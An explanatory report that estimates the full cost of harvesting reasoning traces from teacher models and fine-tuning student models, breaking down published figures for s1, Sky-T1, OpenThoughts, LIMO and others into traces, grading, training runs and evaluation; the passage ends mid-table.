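# What it costs to harvest reasoning traces and fine-tune a student model

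## How a student model is trained on another model's reasoning, and what each step costs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper. A common form uses reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many language models write before they answer. A developer harvests these traces by sending the teacher many questions and saving its working and answers, then trains the student to reproduce the saved text.

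The student is often an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some developers have announced training costs of $50 or $450 for such students, but these figures cover only the last training run. The full cost matters for judging the risk of open-weight models because it helps determine how many people could afford to add a dangerous ability to one. Leaving out most of the work makes that number look higher than it is.

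### From prompts to a tested student

The first step is to collect prompts, the questions the teacher model will answer. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from an existing collection of online mathematics problems, and 182 came from Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students. The only cost of public question sets like these is the labor of finding and cleaning them. A developer can also have a language model write the questions and pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written and machine-written questions from 27 sources for coding, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. If no suitable questions exist and an expert has to write them, the developer pays for the expert's time by the hour.

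Next the developer queries the teacher, normally through an API, a paid connection to a model running on its owner's machines. The owner charges one rate for prompt tokens and a higher rate for output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. Several companies hide the reasoning but still charge for all of it. The example bill in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were for reasoning that the customer can view only as a summary. A query can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these hidden tokens. If it reaches its length limit before the answer starts, the customer may pay for the reasoning and get no visible answer.

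Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same arrangement. The customer pays for the full internal reasoning whether the response includes a summary of it or none of it. According to another Anthropic page, the displayed text is "never the raw chain of thought". Google appears to charge the same way. A thread on its developer forum, *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*, quotes documentation that adds thinking tokens to output tokens when calculating the price.

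A developer harvesting traces from a closed teacher can be billed for far more tokens than it can train on. It might pay for 10,000 tokens and receive only a much shorter summary. With an open-weight teacher, the whole trace is visible, and the developer can also run the model on rented processors and pay by the hour instead of by the token.

Trace length varies with the teacher and the subject. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists an average of 5,058 tokens for the s1 training set, whose traces came from Google's Gemini, and 10,038 for a second version with traces from DeepSeek-R1. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), the teacher Qwen3.5-397B averaged 604 tokens on the arithmetic problems in MultiArith and 6,923 on the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Another teacher, gpt-oss-120B, averaged 4,191 tokens on the same science questions. The *Compress-Distill*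 averages cover only traces that reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that longer traces more often contain mistakes and backtracking. If they are right, the average length of all the traces paid for is greater than the average for correct ones.

The developer then curates the traces by selecting, checking, cleaning and reformatting them. *Compress-Distill* used rejection sampling, keeping a trace only if its answer was correct. The s1 team instead removed failed queries and traces with formatting faults, then removed questions that either of two existing models could already solve, and finally picked 1,000 examples for variety and length. They did not require correct answers, and their grader, Anthropic's paid model Claude, judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 correct. To identify the questions the two models could solve, Claude had to grade about 103,000 answers,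 two for each of the 51,581 questions left after the first removals. Curation can therefore incur charges for tokens and processor time, as well as wages if people read the traces.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token at every position in each trace. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the adjustment is larger where the student gave the teacher's token a lower probability. Most developers pay for this step by the GPU-hour, the rental of one graphics processor for one hour. Some managed services charge by the token instead. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate per-token rates for reading prompts, generating text and training. OpenAI bills supervised fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training dataset, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning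 API*, but charges by the hour for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

Testing the student takes processor time because it has to write out its reasoning on every test question. At the average lengths Muennighoff and colleagues report for one of their models, a single pass over their three benchmarks comes to about 2.5 million tokens, roughly half the size of the s1 training set. Testing also takes labour. An error in the Gemini API repeatedly disrupted their attempts to test the teacher for comparison, so they entered all 30 questions of one mathematics exam by hand through its website.

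If the student tests poorly, the developer returns to an earlier step. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to develop the dataset they released, typically fine-tuning a student on 31,600 examples each time. They describe this kind of exploration as "prohibitively expensive for many researchers" because of the cost of teacher queries and training.

### The cost equation

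Adding up the steps gives:

**Full cost = prompts + (kept traces ÷ yield) × tokens per query × price per token + curation + number of runs × GPU-hours per run × hourly price + evaluation + staff**

or, in symbols,

F = A + (K ÷ y) × t × p + B + R × g × h + E + S

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writing or collecting prompts | Dollars, from tokens or wages |
| K | Traces in the final training set | Traces |
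| y | Yield, the share of paid queries that end up in the training set | Fraction between 0 and 1 |
| t | Billed tokens per query, hidden reasoning included | Tokens |
| p | Price per token | Dollars |
| B | Curation | Dollars, from tokens and GPU-hours |
| R | Training runs, failed ones included | Runs |
| g | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours |
| h | Price of a GPU-hour | Dollars |
| E | Evaluation | Dollars, from GPU-hours and tokens |
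| S | Staff time not already counted under another term | Dollars |

A developer who wants 1,000 usable traces and expects to keep half of what the teacher returns needs 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000 queries. At 10,000 billed tokens per query, that is 20 million tokens, which cost $200 at $10 per million.

The result depends heavily on yield. The s1 team kept 1,000 traces from 59,029 questions, a yield of 1.7%, and at that rate 1,000 traces would cost about $5,900. Batches that a developer pays for and then abandons also lower the yield. A week after releasing s1, its developers replaced every trace in the training set with a new one from DeepSeek-R1, which produced a better student. They also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which did worse than DeepSeek's.

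The training term is a simplification because it treats all runs as equally long. Muennighoff and colleagues used 7 GPU-hours to train on their 1,000 selected examples and 394 for a comparison run on all 59,000. When runs differ this much, it is better to add up each run's hours.

### From model size to GPU-hours

Anyone who knows the size of the student and of the training set can estimate g before renting anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the standard approximation:

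Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute, counted in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training tokens are the tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes over it. The rule is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so the parameter count should include only the active ones.

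A GPU has a peak speed, and real training reaches only part of it, a share known as utilisation. Dividing by both turns operations into time:

GPU-hours ≈ (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The s1 run can be used to check the rule. The developers trained a student with 32 billion parameters for five passes over 4.7 million tokens, or 23.5 million training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. For Nvidia's H100, the GPU used for s1, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the job would take about 2.5 GPU-hours. It took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 6.9 GPU-hours, so utilisation was about 18%. Short runs spread over many processors tend to lose time to loading and communication, which may explain the difference. An estimate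 from the rule can be too low by a factor of two or three on a small job.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of training on the 1,000 traces in the example. If all 10,000 tokens of each trace are visible and used for training, and a 32-billion-parameter student makes five passes over them, the run processes 50 million tokens and takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 5 GPU-hours at the Commission's utilisation, or 15 at the s1 team's. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs between $16 and $44, compared with $200 for the traces.

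### What different totals include

That $16 to $44 is the final-run cost, g × h in the equation. Developers probably quote it because it is a real expense and easy to measure. But it leaves out every other term and sets R to one, so it is a poor guide to what a second group would need to spend to build a similar model from scratch.

Leaving out the compute used to generate traces can change a comparison between training methods as well as a total. Thinking Machines estimated that a student trained on 400,000 prompts required 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations for the teacher and 3.8 × 10²⁰ for the student, so writing the traces took about 2.2 times as much compute as learning from them. The company then compared continuing supervised fine-tuning, up to an extrapolated 2 million prompts, with switching to on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher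 scores each token. This took one-ninth as much compute as fine-tuning if the traces already existed, as they do in subjects with a good public dataset, and about one-thirtieth as much if the developer had to generate them.

The European Commission draws the boundary differently again in its guidelines on whether a model crosses the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Those thresholds are measured in operations, not money. A developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100, which is the same logic as dividing by yield. The guidelines exempt evaluation and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer throws away. That may be reasonable for a legal threshold, but the full cost includes those GPU-hours.

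### Calls to the teacher and distinct prompts

The equation has separate terms for prompts and queries, and the two need not rise together. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) sets a limit on each. The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls a developer can make to the teacher, and the data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts the developer has. If Q is larger than D, the developer can repeat some prompts, for example where the first answer was wrong. If Q is smaller than D, the developer has to choose which prompts to use.

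The 2,000 queries in the example could be 2,000 prompts asked once each or 125 prompts asked 16 times each. The teacher's owner would charge about the same for either, but the cost of the prompts could differ a great deal. Libon and colleagues point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale and that developers can't simply get more on demand. Guha and colleagues found that sampling several answers per question could enlarge a question source at least 16-fold, with significant gains for the student. A developer with few prompts can therefore make up part of the shortage by paying for more queries.

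Libon and colleagues count only queries and prompts as costs. They treat all work on the developer's own machines, including filtering and training the student, as free, because a provider governs access to its API while local computation depends on the developer's own resources. *BRIDGE* (2025), which proposes a method for distilling on a small budget, also limits calls to the teacher and assumes that local computation costs effectively nothing by comparison. It counts calls rather than tokens, so a query with 300 tokens of reasoning uses as much of the budget as one with 30,000. These are sensible choices for studying what a provider can restrict or how to get more out of each call, but they do not give a price. Under either scheme, the thousand or so training runs behind *OpenThoughts* would cost nothing, whereas the equation includes the cost of every run in R × g × h.

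## What the $50 and $450 training figures counted

Both figures date from early 2025 and are for 32-billion-parameter students made from the same free model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The $50 figure is for s1, and the $450 figure is for Sky-T1, a model from a UC Berkeley group called NovaSky. People still repeat them. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes from November, Hanada (2026) tells students that fine-tuning s1 takes about seven GPU-hours and costs "a few tens of dollars (!)". That is correct for the fine-tuning. Hanada also explains how the s1 team chose its training examples, but doesn't say what that cost.

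### One training run at several prices

The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours, so its cost depends only on the price of a GPU-hour. Kellogg (2025), an early source of the lowest figure, wrote "so what, ~$6?" in *Bluesky Thread* on 3 February. That implies $0.87 per GPU-hour, about a third of the other prices people have given for the same run. Three days later, Gülen (2025), in *This $6 AI model called s1 just challenged OpenAI's o1*, stated the figure without a question mark, reporting "a training cost of just $6".

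Niklas Muennighoff, one of the lead developers, told TechCrunch he could rent the computing power for about $20 (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*), which works out to $2.88 per GPU-hour. A listener's notes on a podcast interview with Muennighoff (sushantvema, *Inside s1*) put 16 H100s at $40 an hour, which would make the run $17. Muennighoff told Mashable that the cost was an estimate based on the running time and the number of GPUs (Mauran, *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*). "Under $50" is true at any price below $7.21 per GPU-hour, so it looks like a loose ceiling on a cost of about $20.

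Muennighoff and colleagues did part of the work on Marlowe, a GPU cluster that Stanford helps to fund, so they may have paid less than the dollar figure. That figure is what an outsider would pay to rent the same machines.

Journalists then applied the $50 figure to more than training. TWIML AI's podcast *Inside s1* (2025) accurately describes the model in its title as costing under $50 "to train". SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) uses "developed" instead, which would cover the whole project. HackerNoon's *Can a powerful AI model be built on a budget* states that the researchers paid the $50 to Google for Gemini tokens, the one large expense that the figure certainly excludes.

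### The 59,029 queries behind 1,000 traces

The s1 team used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a Google model that showed its reasoning, as the teacher. The table shows how many examples remained after each stage of selection.

| Stage | Examples removed | Examples left | What the stage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying Gemini | | 59,029 | One query per question |
| API errors | 4,913 | 54,116 | Nothing further |
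| Format check | 2,535 | 51,581 | A text search for faults such as references to missing images |
| Difficulty filter | 27,085 | 24,496 | An answer to every question from each of two Qwen models, and Claude to grade them |
| Final selection | 23,496 | 1,000 | Claude to sort questions by subject, and the length of each trace |

The final selection relied partly on judgement. The team took 384 examples from question sets it already trusted, mostly questions Gemini had answered correctly. For the rest, a program picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces.

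Gemini's reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens per question, or about 212 million tokens over 59,029 questions, not counting the written answers. That is 45 times the 4.7 million tokens in the finished training set.

The s1 team probably paid nothing for the reasoning traces. Google's *Pricing models*, a price list from February 2025, does not list the Flash Thinking model, and a reply in a developer forum thread, *Clarification on Gemini 2.0 Pro API Pricing and Rate Limits*, describes Google's experimental models as "free-only". A reply to hong_jackey's thread *Has the RPM (requests per minute) for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental* gives the limits on free access as 10 requests a minute and fewer than 1,500 a day. If the same limits had applied to the s1 team, its 59,029 queries would have taken about 39 days.

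A developer without free access would have paid by the token. The table gives the price of 212 million output tokens on four Google models.

| Model | Date of price | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 212 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.40 | $85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2025 | $5.00 | $1,060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, with thinking | Spring 2025 | $3.50 | $740 |
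| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Late 2026 | $3.75 | $800 |

The $85 estimate is probably too low, because ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash was not a reasoning model. When Google began selling a Flash model with thinking a few months later, it charged almost six times as much for thinking output as for ordinary output. So $740 is the better estimate of what s1's traces were worth, and it is 37 times the cost of the training run. The price of this class of model has not fallen since, although the models are much stronger. Google has announced that the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash output will double to $7.50 in January 2027.

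Pricing only the 1,000 traces in the published dataset at the $3.50 rate gives $16. That is too low because it omits the cost of traces that were generated but not kept, which dividing by yield includes.

The difficulty filter added the cost of grading with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each grading call took the question, the attempt and the correct solution as input and produced a verdict with an explanation. If each call used 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it cost 0.6 cents, and the 103,000 verdicts cost about $620. The actual lengths could easily be half or double those, but the grading probably cost about as much as the traces would have.

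A second team could avoid some of this waste by running the difficulty filter before querying Gemini, which would cut the queries by about half. The filter uses only the question, its reference solution and the two Qwen models' answers. But a developer learns a trace's length only after generating it.

### What the selection experiments mean for cost

Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether the careful selection was worth it by training student models on other subsets of the same traces. Their hardest test was AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

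| Training set | AIME24 | Correct out of 30 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 11 | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen for variety of subject | 26.7% | 8 | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The s1 selection of 1,000 | 50.0% | 15 | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 16 | 92.8% | 58.1% |

They also trained a student on the 1,000 longest traces. It did slightly better than s1 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but worse on AIME24. The paper reports that the three weaker selection rules lowered AIME24 scores by around 30% on average. This probably means 30% of the score rather than 30 percentage points, because random selection lowered the score by 13 points and selection for variety lowered it by 23.

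AIME24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so the 95% interval for the full dataset is wide, from 13 points worse than s1 to 20 points better. The AIME24 result alone therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit from the other 58,000 traces. On the other two benchmarks, which have more questions, the two students score within a point of each other.

At $2.88 per GPU-hour, the 394 GPU-hours of training on everything would cost $1,140, against $20 for the selection. Selection therefore saved about $1,120 in training, but it saved nothing on the traces, because Gemini had already written all of them. Taking the $740 price for traces and the $620 estimate for grading, the two routes compare as follows:

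- **All 59,000 traces:** $740 for traces + $1,140 for training = $1,880
- **The selected 1,000:** $740 for traces + $620 for grading + $20 for training = $1,380

The training bill fell by 98% and the combined bill by about a quarter.

These results include a version of s1 that does cost under $50. A developer who wanted 1,000 random traces with no formatting faults would need about 1,140 queries, costing around $14, and the training run would bring the total to about $35. But that student solved 11 of the 30 AIME24 problems, compared with 15 for s1 and 8 for the Qwen model before any training. s1 solved four more because its traces were chosen from a large pool.

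The s1 team also didn't save on training, since it had to do the 394-hour run to find out that it was unnecessary, but readers of the paper can skip that run.

The paper describes at least seven training runs besides the one in the headline: three on the weaker selections, one on the full dataset, two on the later sets of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, and one on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens. The cutoff truncated 74% of the examples, and many lost their answers, so the student had less practice at stopping. It scored 30% on AIME24 and used almost 21,000 thinking tokens per problem, while a student trained on the full-length examples scored 50% and used 7,000.

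Testing also used many tokens. In one experiment, the developers had the student answer each AIME24 problem repeatedly until its reasoning was under 3,500 tokens, which took an average of 655 tries per problem. Even if they stopped every attempt at the limit, producing this one point on a graph took about 69 million tokens, almost three times as many as the student processed in training.

The table combines these items at rental and API prices. It counts each smaller run as taking as long as the final one, which underestimates the training time for the longer DeepSeek traces.

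| Item in the s1 project | Quantity | Estimated cost | In the published figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini traces | 212 million tokens | $85 to $740 | No |
| Grading by Claude | 103,000 answers | $620 | No |
| Final training run | 6.9 GPU-hours | $20 | Yes |
| Seven other training runs | About 436 GPU-hours | $1,260 | No |
| Qwen's answers, subject labels, later traces, evaluation, staff | | Not priced | No |

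The priced items total $2,000 to $2,600, which is at least 100 times the $20 but still a small sum for a research project. The unpriced row includes ten authors' time, which was probably worth far more than the priced items combined.

### Sky-T1's $450

NovaSky trained Sky-T1 for 19 hours on 8 H100s, or 152 GPU-hours. In its announcement, *Sky-T1*, NovaSky put the cost at about $450 based on the prices of Lambda, a cloud company that donated computing power to the project. That works out to $2.96 per GPU-hour, almost the same as Muennighoff's price.

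The difference between $20 and $450 therefore comes from the amount of training. The s1 student made five passes over 1,000 examples, or 5,000 readings, while Sky-T1 made three passes over about 17,000, or about 51,000 readings. Each Sky-T1 reading also used about twice as much GPU time, at 10.7 GPU-seconds compared with 5.0. One possible reason is that NovaSky kept part of the training state outside GPU memory, which lets a large model fit on fewer GPUs but slows training.

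The $450 excludes the cost of generating the traces. NovaSky generated them with a teacher model, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which took processor time or paid hosting. NovaSky kept a mathematics trace only if its final answer matched the published one, and a coding trace only if the program passed its tests. *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* (2025), the model's download page, describes the result as 17,000 "verified correct responses". The announcement does not give the number of traces that failed these checks.

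Bespoke Labs, a company, repeated the project with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. According to its *Bespoke-Stratos*, NovaSky's answer checker often failed to find the answer in a mathematics solution and so rejected correct work. When Bespoke Labs replaced the checker with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, the share of solutions it kept rose from 25% to 73%. Getting the 10,000 mathematics traces that Sky-T1 used would take 40,000 queries at the lower rate and about 13,700 at the higher one. QwQ's traces may have passed at a different rate, but a faulty checker can nearly triple the cost of traces without anyone noticing, because the rejected traces look like the teacher's mistakes.

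NovaSky had run into the same problem with code. QwQ sometimes put its program in the middle of a response, where the checker missed it, and only about 25% of its solutions to one set of coding problems appeared correct. After NovaSky used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the traces in a standard layout, the figure rose above 90%. The rewriting was probably cheap. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, so rewriting 17,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each would have cost about $64. Rewriting the rejected traces as well would have cost more.

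The $450 also leaves out the attempts before the final run. NovaSky first trained students with 7 and 14 billion parameters and saw only modest gains. One 14-billion-parameter student went from 42.6% to 46.3% on a coding benchmark, and the smaller students often produced repetitive text. Bespoke Labs later raised a 7-billion-parameter student's AIME24 score from 10% to 20%, and suggests that better traces may be the reason. If so, NovaSky's choice of teacher may have led it to use a larger student that cost more to train.

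NovaSky first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, raising its AIME24 score from 16.7% to 43.3%. When the team added coding examples, the score fell to 36.7%. The team concluded that mathematics and coding call for different styles of reasoning and added harder problems of both kinds. The score returned to 43.3%, and coding scores improved. NovaSky therefore did at least three training runs at the 32-billion-parameter size, and the $450 covers only the last one.

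The fall from 43.3% to 36.7% is a difference of two correct answers, from 13 to 11. Differences in testing can change a score by more than that. NovaSky reports 16.7% for the untrained Qwen model, or 5 correct answers, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 26.7%, or 8, for the same model. NovaSky may have paid for a new round of traces and training because of noise. A developer working with a small test can't easily tell whether a drop is noise, and has to pay for either another round of data or more testing.

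### Four other low-cost claims

Some developers have counted more than the final training run. In an early example, Stanford's *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues priced the data and the training separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on short answers from an OpenAI model, without reasoning traces. Wen and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter student in mathematics (*Light-R1*, 2025). VibeThinker, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), has only 1.5 billion parameters and learned from example solutions, then from scores on its own attempts.

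| Model | Traces | GPU-hours | Stated cost | What the cost included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 short answers | 24 (A100) | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | API charges for the data and one training run |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (2025) | 17,000 | Not stated | $800 | Generating the traces with DeepSeek-R1; training excluded |
| Light-R1-32B (2025) | 76,000, then 3,000 harder ones | 576 (H800) | About $1,000 | GPU rental for training; traces excluded |
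| VibeThinker-1.5B (2025) | Not stated | About 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | GPU rental for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

It is hard to rank these models by cost from the last column because Bespoke-Stratos's $800 paid for traces and Sky-T1's $450 paid for training. The two students had the same starting model, the same training recipe and similar numbers of examples, so adding the two figures gives a more complete price for either of roughly $1,250, before failed attempts and staff.

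GPU prices differ as well. The Light-R1 figure works out to $1.74 per GPU-hour and the VibeThinker figure to $2.00. At NovaSky's rate of $2.96, Light-R1's training would have cost $1,700.

Bespoke Labs spent $800 on 17,000 traces, or 4.7 cents for each trace in the final set. At that rate, the 76,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces used to train Light-R1 would have cost about $3,600, more than three times the stated cost of training on them. Alpaca's developers may have spent up to five times as much on data as on training, even though their examples contained no long reasoning. Developers who report only GPU rental often leave out the larger expense.

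VibeThinker is probably an exception. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of processor time because the student has to generate many attempts at each problem. VibeThinker took 3,900 GPU-hours, more than 25 times as many as Sky-T1, for a student one-twentieth of the size. DeepSeek-R1 is probably an exception for the same reason. DeepSeek made it for $300,000, according to the summary beneath the headline of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

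### When the final run is the right price

The $50 and $450 figures are accurate as the price of repeating the last step. Both teams published their traces, code and finished models, so a reader can download the data, rent the GPUs and run that step for roughly the advertised price. sushantvema records this argument in the podcast notes, which say that anyone should be able to replicate the results because the datasets are public. NovaSky addresses the reader directly in the title of its announcement, "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". Stanford ACM, a student group, presented s1 in a workshop write-up titled *Training a reasoning model for free (almost)*.

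But repeating the same training run has little value, because the resulting model is already free to download. The low price becomes useful when someone uses the published traces for something new, such as training a different student. Bespoke Labs, for example, had already paid for the traces behind its larger student, so its 7-billion-parameter model needed only another training run.

Most of these projects also drew on work that someone else had paid for. NovaSky took its science and puzzle examples from an earlier project, STILL-2. Bespoke Labs adapted NovaSky's data pipeline. Ryan Marten used Bespoke Labs software to generate the DeepSeek-R1 traces for the second version of s1. Reusing earlier work lowered each team's costs, and none of the published figures includes what that work cost.

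For risk assessment, the right figure depends on whether a suitable set of traces is already public. If it is, as has been the case in mathematics and coding since early 2025, the first developer's spending is no longer a barrier to others, and the next person pays little more than the cost of the final training run. Where no such set exists, someone has to pay for the questions, the traces and the checking before a $20 training run can be useful.

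## Experiments on how many traces are needed and how many are thrown away

A developer who can't download suitable traces has to decide how many to buy. The most detailed public evidence on how many are needed comes from *OpenThoughts*, the project described earlier that did a thousand-odd training runs.

Guha and colleagues split building a training set into six steps: finding questions, mixing sources, filtering questions, deciding how many answers to collect for each question, filtering answers and choosing a teacher. At each step, they built a set of 31,600 traces for every option and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a free model with 7 billion parameters, on each set. They scored the students on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, then carried the best option into the next step.

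Comparing the 62 sources of questions took 1.96 million traces from DeepSeek-R1, which would have cost about $92,000 at the 4.7 cents that Bespoke Labs paid for each DeepSeek-R1 trace it kept. The resulting rankings are now free to read. The best and worst sources of coding questions produced students 17 points apart on average. The choice of source mattered more than variety, since a mix of the two best coding sources beat a mix of 16 by about 5 points.

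### The price of each further gain

The final recipe produced 1.2 million traces. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter student's scores at three training set sizes, with LiveCodeBench as the coding test.

| Traces | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
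| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

The traces in the 12,000 set averaged 11,600 tokens. A trace of that length costs 4.4 cents at $3.75 per million tokens, the late-2026 price of Gemini 3.7 Flash output. Guha and colleagues used an open-weight teacher, so 4.4 cents is a market price for the same amount of reasoning, not what they paid. The training costs below assume five passes, 50% utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour.

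| Step up in size | Times more traces | AIME24 gain | Added traces | Added training | Cost per AIME24 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to 12,000 | | 19.0 points | $520 | $50 | $30 |
| 12,000 to 100,000 | 8.3 | 20.3 points | $3,830 | $360 | $210 |
| 100,000 to 1.2 million | 12 | 14.7 points | $47,900 | $4,500 | $3,600 |

Each point gained on AIME24 took over 100 times as many traces in the last step as in the first. On MATH500, the last 1.1 million traces added only one point, because the student was already scoring near the maximum. LiveCodeBench, however, made most of its gain in the last step. Guha and colleagues noticed that coding scores dipped at 100,000 traces, entirely on easy problems, which may exaggerate that gain. They also changed the learning rate and batch size as the sets grew, so the number of traces isn't the only difference between the rows.

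### Why 817 examples can be enough

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.1% on AIME with 817 examples, slightly above the OpenThoughts student's score with 100,000. At 4.4 cents each, 817 traces cost $36.

Finding LIMO's 817 problems almost certainly cost far more than generating the traces selected for them. LIMO started with tens of millions of problems and had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempt them, dropping those it could solve within a few tries. Stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, then tried the remaining problems several times, and only those on which even these models often failed were kept. One 500-token attempt at each of 10 million problems would take 5 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as the s1 training set contains. If 100,000 problems had reached the stronger models and each had received four attempts at 4.4 cents each, that stage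 would have cost $17,600. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones could be quite different.

Ye and colleagues explain their result with their LIMO hypothesis, which holds that a few examples are enough if the student already picked up the relevant knowledge in its original training and the examples show it how to use that knowledge in long, careful reasoning. They note that Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. On this view, the expensive part of the training took place before the developer downloaded the model.

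A small set of traces seems to help a stronger student more. LIMO's student had 32 billion parameters. In OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on their own data and on several public datasets, including LIMO's. Their own data did better across the dataset sizes they compared.

They also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 100,000 traces as the Qwen student. Llama's AIME24 score rose from 4.7% to 37.0%, while Qwen's rose from 15.0% to 54.3%. The 17-point gap between the two trained students is larger than the gain from the last 1.1 million traces, which would have cost about $52,000, including training. Both base models are free, so choosing the better one adds no cost.

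The length of the reasoning also affects the student's score. Guha and colleagues took the 12,000 traces and cut the passages where the teacher expressed doubt and rechecked its work, which shortened the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 330. The resulting student scored 5.0% on AIME24, lower than it scored before fine-tuning. When they instead dropped every trace above 8,192 tokens, the student scored 22.0%, although this also left fewer traces to train on. A developer probably can't save much by buying short traces.

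If a few examples can draw out what a model knows, something else must explain why the student kept improving up to 1.2 million traces. Practice is a likely explanation, since a student that can sometimes solve a type of problem learns to solve it more reliably. But on a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, the student's score fell from 12.7% before training to 10.2% after 1.2 million traces. That is one benchmark and one small student, but it suggests that reasoning traces are a poor way to supply missing facts unless they cover the subject.

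### Repeated answers and discarded ones

Reusing questions seems to do the student little harm. Guha and colleagues compared one, four and 16 answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600, so the sets with 16 answers needed only about 2,000 questions. For science questions, average scores across all benchmarks ranged from 34.2 to 36.2, with no clear penalty for fewer questions. The final recipe used 16 answers per question throughout, so 1.2 million traces needed roughly 75,000 questions. Sixteen answers cost about 70 cents at the rate above, so a developer who pays an expert several dollars for a question has a strong reason to reuse it.

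Filtering questions before sending them to the teacher also helped. The best methods had a cheap model rate each question's difficulty, or answer it briefly and keep the questions with the longest answers. They improved average scores in mathematics and code by 4% to 6% over random choice. To get 850,000 mathematics traces, Guha and colleagues filtered 3 million questions. Buying one full trace for each question would have cost about $130,000, while 500-token answers to all of them from a model priced like GPT-4o-mini would have cost about $900.

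Filtering the teacher's answers helped much less. Guha and colleagues collected 63,200 answers and kept half. In mathematics, students trained on a random half scored 41.6 on average, those trained on a half verified by a GPT model scored 40.0, and those trained on all the answers scored 41.9. Some filters did slightly better in code and science, but none by enough to justify the lost data, and the final recipe doesn't filter answers. Throwing away half of the 63,200 traces wastes about $1,400.

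This may not hold for larger students. On an earlier set of 114,000 traces, checking the answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. A stricter checker cut the same set to 83,000 traces, and the student's MATH500 score fell from 89.0% to 82.2%.

The next table gives the yield in three experiments where Guha and colleagues did check answers. Two of these experiments used a legal task, labelling US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither.

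| Task and teacher | Check | Traces bought | Traces kept | Yield | Cost per kept trace at 4.4 cents |
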